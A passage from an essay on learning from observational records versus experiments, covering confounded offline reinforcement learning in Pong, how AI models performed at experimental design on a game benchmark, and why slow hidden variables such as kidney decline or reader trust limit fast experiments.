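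Records of someone else's actions can be misleading even when they include rewards. In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) recorded an expert system playing Pong and hid the opponent's side of the screen from the system that learned from the recordings. The expert tended to hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so centre shots seemed much better in the recordings than they were. Standard learning methods failed on these recordings. A standard method that played the game itself with half the screen hidden also failed, so acting doesn't automatically make up for missing information.

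Their remedy is to assume the worst about outcomes missing from the records. Suppose the expert plays to the centre 20% of the time and wins 90% of those points, and plays to the side 80% of the time and wins 60% of those. If it had played to the centre the other 80% of the time, it might have lost every one of those points. The guaranteed success rate for centre shots is therefore only 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%, compared with 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% for side shots, so a cautious learner would choose the side. This approach beat standard methods on all 12 Atari games they tested with hidden information. But it can be too cautious, since the true success rate for centre shots could be anywhere from 18% to 98%.

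### Models that already learn by acting

Kirk and Krueger were writing about models trained almost entirely on fixed datasets, with a small amount of further training. That description no longer fits frontier models, which also get extensive reinforcement learning on tasks such as writing code and using tools. This adds the results of the models' own actions to their training data, so part of their training consists of interventions.

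*Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* had argued for a change in this direction, on the grounds that predicting internet text was the wrong thing to scale. One commenter objected that reinforcement learning needs far more data than learning from text, and that text compactly records powerful ideas that people developed over centuries. These objections are reasons to combine text with interaction, which is roughly what developers now do.

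CausalGame suggests that the chance to experiment isn't enough if a model experiments badly. The models could set the antenna's protection to any level, and a few controlled comparisons would have tested whether protecting it helped. But in 74% of sessions on the antenna scenarios, the model tried no more than two values for at least one of the seven parts. In almost 10%, it found a suitably weak antenna and then submitted a stronger one. In one session, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 70% survival with a weak antenna, then doubled the antenna's protection in its final design.

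Chance may explain some of these mistakes. If a model divides its 200 drones equally among ten designs, each design gets 20, and the standard error of the difference between two designs is about 14 points. That is about as large as the gap of 10 to 17 points between the best model and the best possible designs. With 100 drones for each of two designs, the standard error is about 6 points. Even an ideal experimenter would sometimes choose the wrong design with this budget, so the optimum is an unfairly high standard. But chance can't explain why so many models barely varied some of the parts.

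### Why fast experiments help less with slow variables

Intervention addresses the problem of data confined to a submanifold, because an experimenter can move the system in a direction the data doesn't cover. Turning off the heating, for example, shows within hours how the house behaves when it gets cold. But when there is a slow hidden variable, even a large, well-designed, randomised experiment can give results that hold only for that variable's present value.

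Suppose each milligram of a drug raises its level in a patient's blood by 1 unit in year two. By year nine, the patient's kidneys are failing and each milligram raises the level by 2 units. Thousands of randomised doses in year two could show that the effect is 1.00, with an error of 0.01. Randomisation removes any confounding from the kidneys, but a year-nine dose based on that estimate would still give the patient twice the intended exposure.

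Fast training environments don't avoid this problem. Reinforcement learning works well on coding tasks because they give results within minutes and can restart from the same point thousands of times, but nobody can reset a person's kidneys or a reader's trust. If a thousand copies of an AI system each work with a different user for a month, they collect a thousand months of experience, but none of it shows what happens in the second month. A simulator could run through the years faster, but someone would first have to build the slow changes into it.

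The worst-case method for Pong has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues assume that the hidden influences take new random values from the same distribution at each step. Their guarantee covers any way those influences might have affected the recorded game, but not a later change in how often each value occurs. Similarly, if the kidneys were healthy throughout the records, applying the worst-case method to those records wouldn't prepare the system for kidney failure.

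Experimenters can sometimes avoid waiting by finding cases in which the slow variable already has different values. A trial of the drug in people with healthy kidneys and people with failing kidneys would reveal both effects within weeks. But the researchers have to measure kidney function. If half the patients had failing kidneys and nobody tested for it, the average measured effect would be 1.5, which is wrong for every patient. A careful analyst might still notice that the responses form two groups and look for the cause.

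Repeated experiments can also help a system keep up with a slow change it doesn't understand. Suppose the doctor varies the dose slightly each month and measures the drug's effect with an error of 0.2. If the effect rises steadily from 1 to 2 over seven years, the doctor would see the change clearly in yearly averages within two or three years. The doctor could then reduce the dose without knowing anything about the kidneys.

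This works because the change measurably affects each month's results and the doctor can correct the dose in time. The news site has neither advantage. Each item of clickbait barely affects later clicks, and repeated experiments would add to the damage they are meant to measure. If readers who lose trust stop visiting, the site can't win them back by changing its headlines.
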